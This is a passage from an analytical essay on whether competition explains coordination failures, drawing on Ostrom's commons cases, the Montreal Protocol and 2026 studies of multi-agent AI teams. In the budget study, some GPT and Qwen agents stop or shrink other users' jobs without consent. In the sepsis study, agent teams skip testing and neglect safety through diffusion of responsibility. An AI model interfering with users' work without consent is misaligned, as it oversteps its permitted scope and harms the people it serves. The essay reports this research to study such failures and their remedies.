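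In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that the argument includes only feedback that makes matters worse and leaves out resistance. New technology has often provoked resistance, from the Luddites who broke machines in 1811 and 1812 to the Hollywood writers who struck over AI in 2023. Jedlička also expects countries to diverge, with the European Union perhaps absorbing job losses better than the United States. Kulveit and colleagues have a partial reply, since they expect AI surveillance to make protest harder and countries that hold back to lose power to those that don't. The Luddites' success was short-lived, but the writers won limits on the use of AI, so the argument needs to specify when resistance will fail.

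In this theory, competition also explains only why institutions would replace people. They would stop serving people because they no longer needed them, and a world government with no rivals and an army of robots wouldn't need its citizens either. Ending competition could therefore slow the third step and still leave people powerless. This is a difficulty for anyone who hopes, as Alexander does, that a single ruler above all competition will solve the problem.

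### Competitors who held back

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom collected cases in which people shared a limited resource for decades or centuries without ruining it. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she describes the fishery at Alanya in Turkey, where about 100 fishers had been fighting over the best spots. In the 1970s they listed all the spots and began to draw lots for them every September. Each boat moved one spot along every day, so everyone had a turn at the good ones. Anyone who took a better spot would meet the fisher assigned to it that day. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 forbade farmers from sending more cows to the shared summer pasture than they could feed over the winter. The official who fined offenders kept half of each fine.

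Countries have also cooperated to limit harm. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to cut production of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and they have since phased out nearly all of them. Few companies made these chemicals, and the treaty restricts trade in them with countries that don't join. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of one banned chemical had risen. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again. But countries may never have faced a prisoner's dilemma over these chemicals, because American officials estimated that the United States would gain from large cuts even if it made them alone.

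Alexander can accept all these cases, since coordination is on his list of restraints. But his supporters could call every failure Moloch and every success coordination, which would be spurious unification. To avoid this, they need conditions for successful coordination that anyone can check before the outcome is known. Game theory and Ostrom's cases suggest four: few actors, visible conduct, repeated dealings and enforcement.

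| | Few actors | Visible conduct | Repeated dealings | Enforcement | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alanya fishery | About 100 | Yes | Daily | By the other fishers | Restraint |
| Montreal Protocol | Few producers | Partly, through air samples | Regular meetings | Trade restrictions | Restraint, with some cheating |
| Biological Weapons Convention (in force since 1975) | Few large powers | No | Regular meetings | Very little | A huge secret Soviet programme |

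The theory fits these three cases, but only by accommodating results that were already known. Ostrom's eight principles, which include monitoring and penalties that start small, fit the cases she drew them from in the same way. Michael Cox and colleagues tested her principles better in 2010 by comparing them with 91 later studies, which mostly supported them.

A recent agreement can be used to test the four conditions by prediction. At the end of September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord has few actors, and they will deal with each other again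 unless one wins decisively enough to end the race. Outsiders can see only the conduct that audits reveal, and a voluntary accord has little enforcement. The four conditions therefore imply that the companies will keep the easy promises and break the burdensome ones when a rival gets close. This prediction fails if several of them delay important releases because of a bad audit while a rival presses ahead.

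### When teams of AI agents fail

With AI agents, researchers can compare rival decision-makers with a single one in the same situation, which they can't do with a real arms race. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared one agent that served every user with teams in which each user had their own agent. They tested five models in 77 scenarios where users shared a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a group order or booking, or a queue for software changes.

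In the budget scenarios, 4 to 16 researchers wanted to run more jobs overnight than their shared budget allowed. With Claude Opus 5, the single agent achieved 64% of the best possible result, and teams whose agents could message each other achieved 30%. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 32% and 12%.

If competition were the whole problem, we would expect the agents to take as much of the budget as they could. GPT and Qwen agents did something like this, stopping or shrinking other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, although runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. But many agents did nothing, and the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% as teams grew from 4 users to 16. The researchers then gave the Claude teams a lead, an extra agent without jobs of its own. Every version of the lead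 helped, and a lead told to rank jobs by value outperformed the single agent in the scenarios with 4 and 8 users.

A lead didn't help with the group orders and bookings. In each of these scenarios, one user made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish, and the single agent fulfilled it about twice as often as the teams did. Someone had nearly always sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had received it in time in only 47% to 67% of runs. Paliskara and colleagues reran the failed Claude runs with different remedies:

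| Remedy | Opus 5 runs that then succeeded | Sonnet 5 runs that then succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 30.3% |
| Only a lead may place the order | 47.4% | 29.4% |
| No order until the agent has read its messages | 73.1% | 62.3% |

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied teams whose members all had the same goal. In one task, either a single agent or a manager with eight programmers wrote software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 27 of them would cost at least $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to choose between the safety target and the cost limit.

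The teams' software caught a smaller share of cases than the single agent's. The gap was 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview, about 35 for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 or less for two weaker models. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute most of this gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Teams tested the complete program less often, noticed harm less often and were less likely to try to fix it. Across all five models, the gap was 24 points. It shrank to 4 when the researchers adjusted for these three behaviours, so the behaviours account for 84% of it.

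That calculation is weaker evidence than an intervention, because something else could have made a run both careless and unsafe. The AI model that labelled the behaviours also knew each run's result. On another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the same behaviours explained the gap much less well. The study covers only Claude models. But the researchers also intervened by changing how the teams worked. Telling every programmer to take responsibility for safety didn't reliably help, and neither did having agents review each other's work. Naming one safety lead with authority over the whole program often helped. Adding a written safety specification made the improvement more reliable and brought the sepsis teams back to the single agent's level.

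Competition doesn't explain all these results, even if they could all be called "coordination failure", because the sepsis teams failed without any competing interests. Their main problem was that nobody took responsibility for the whole program, so a lead helped. The agents placing group orders acted before they had read what others wanted, so they needed a rule about when to act. A lead also helped the idle agents in the budget scenarios, who served competing users, so the two problems don't divide neatly between competing and cooperating teams.

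Similarity among agents may be a third mechanism, because similar agents tend to make the same choice. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine agents that could finish all eight jobs only if at least six agents chose resource A and at least two chose resource B. To vary their choices, the researchers gave each agent in a group a different random number. In one set of 24 groups, the total number of requests for A hardly changed (158 out of 216, against 160), but nine of the groups split their choices well enough to finish every job, without needing a lead or more messages.
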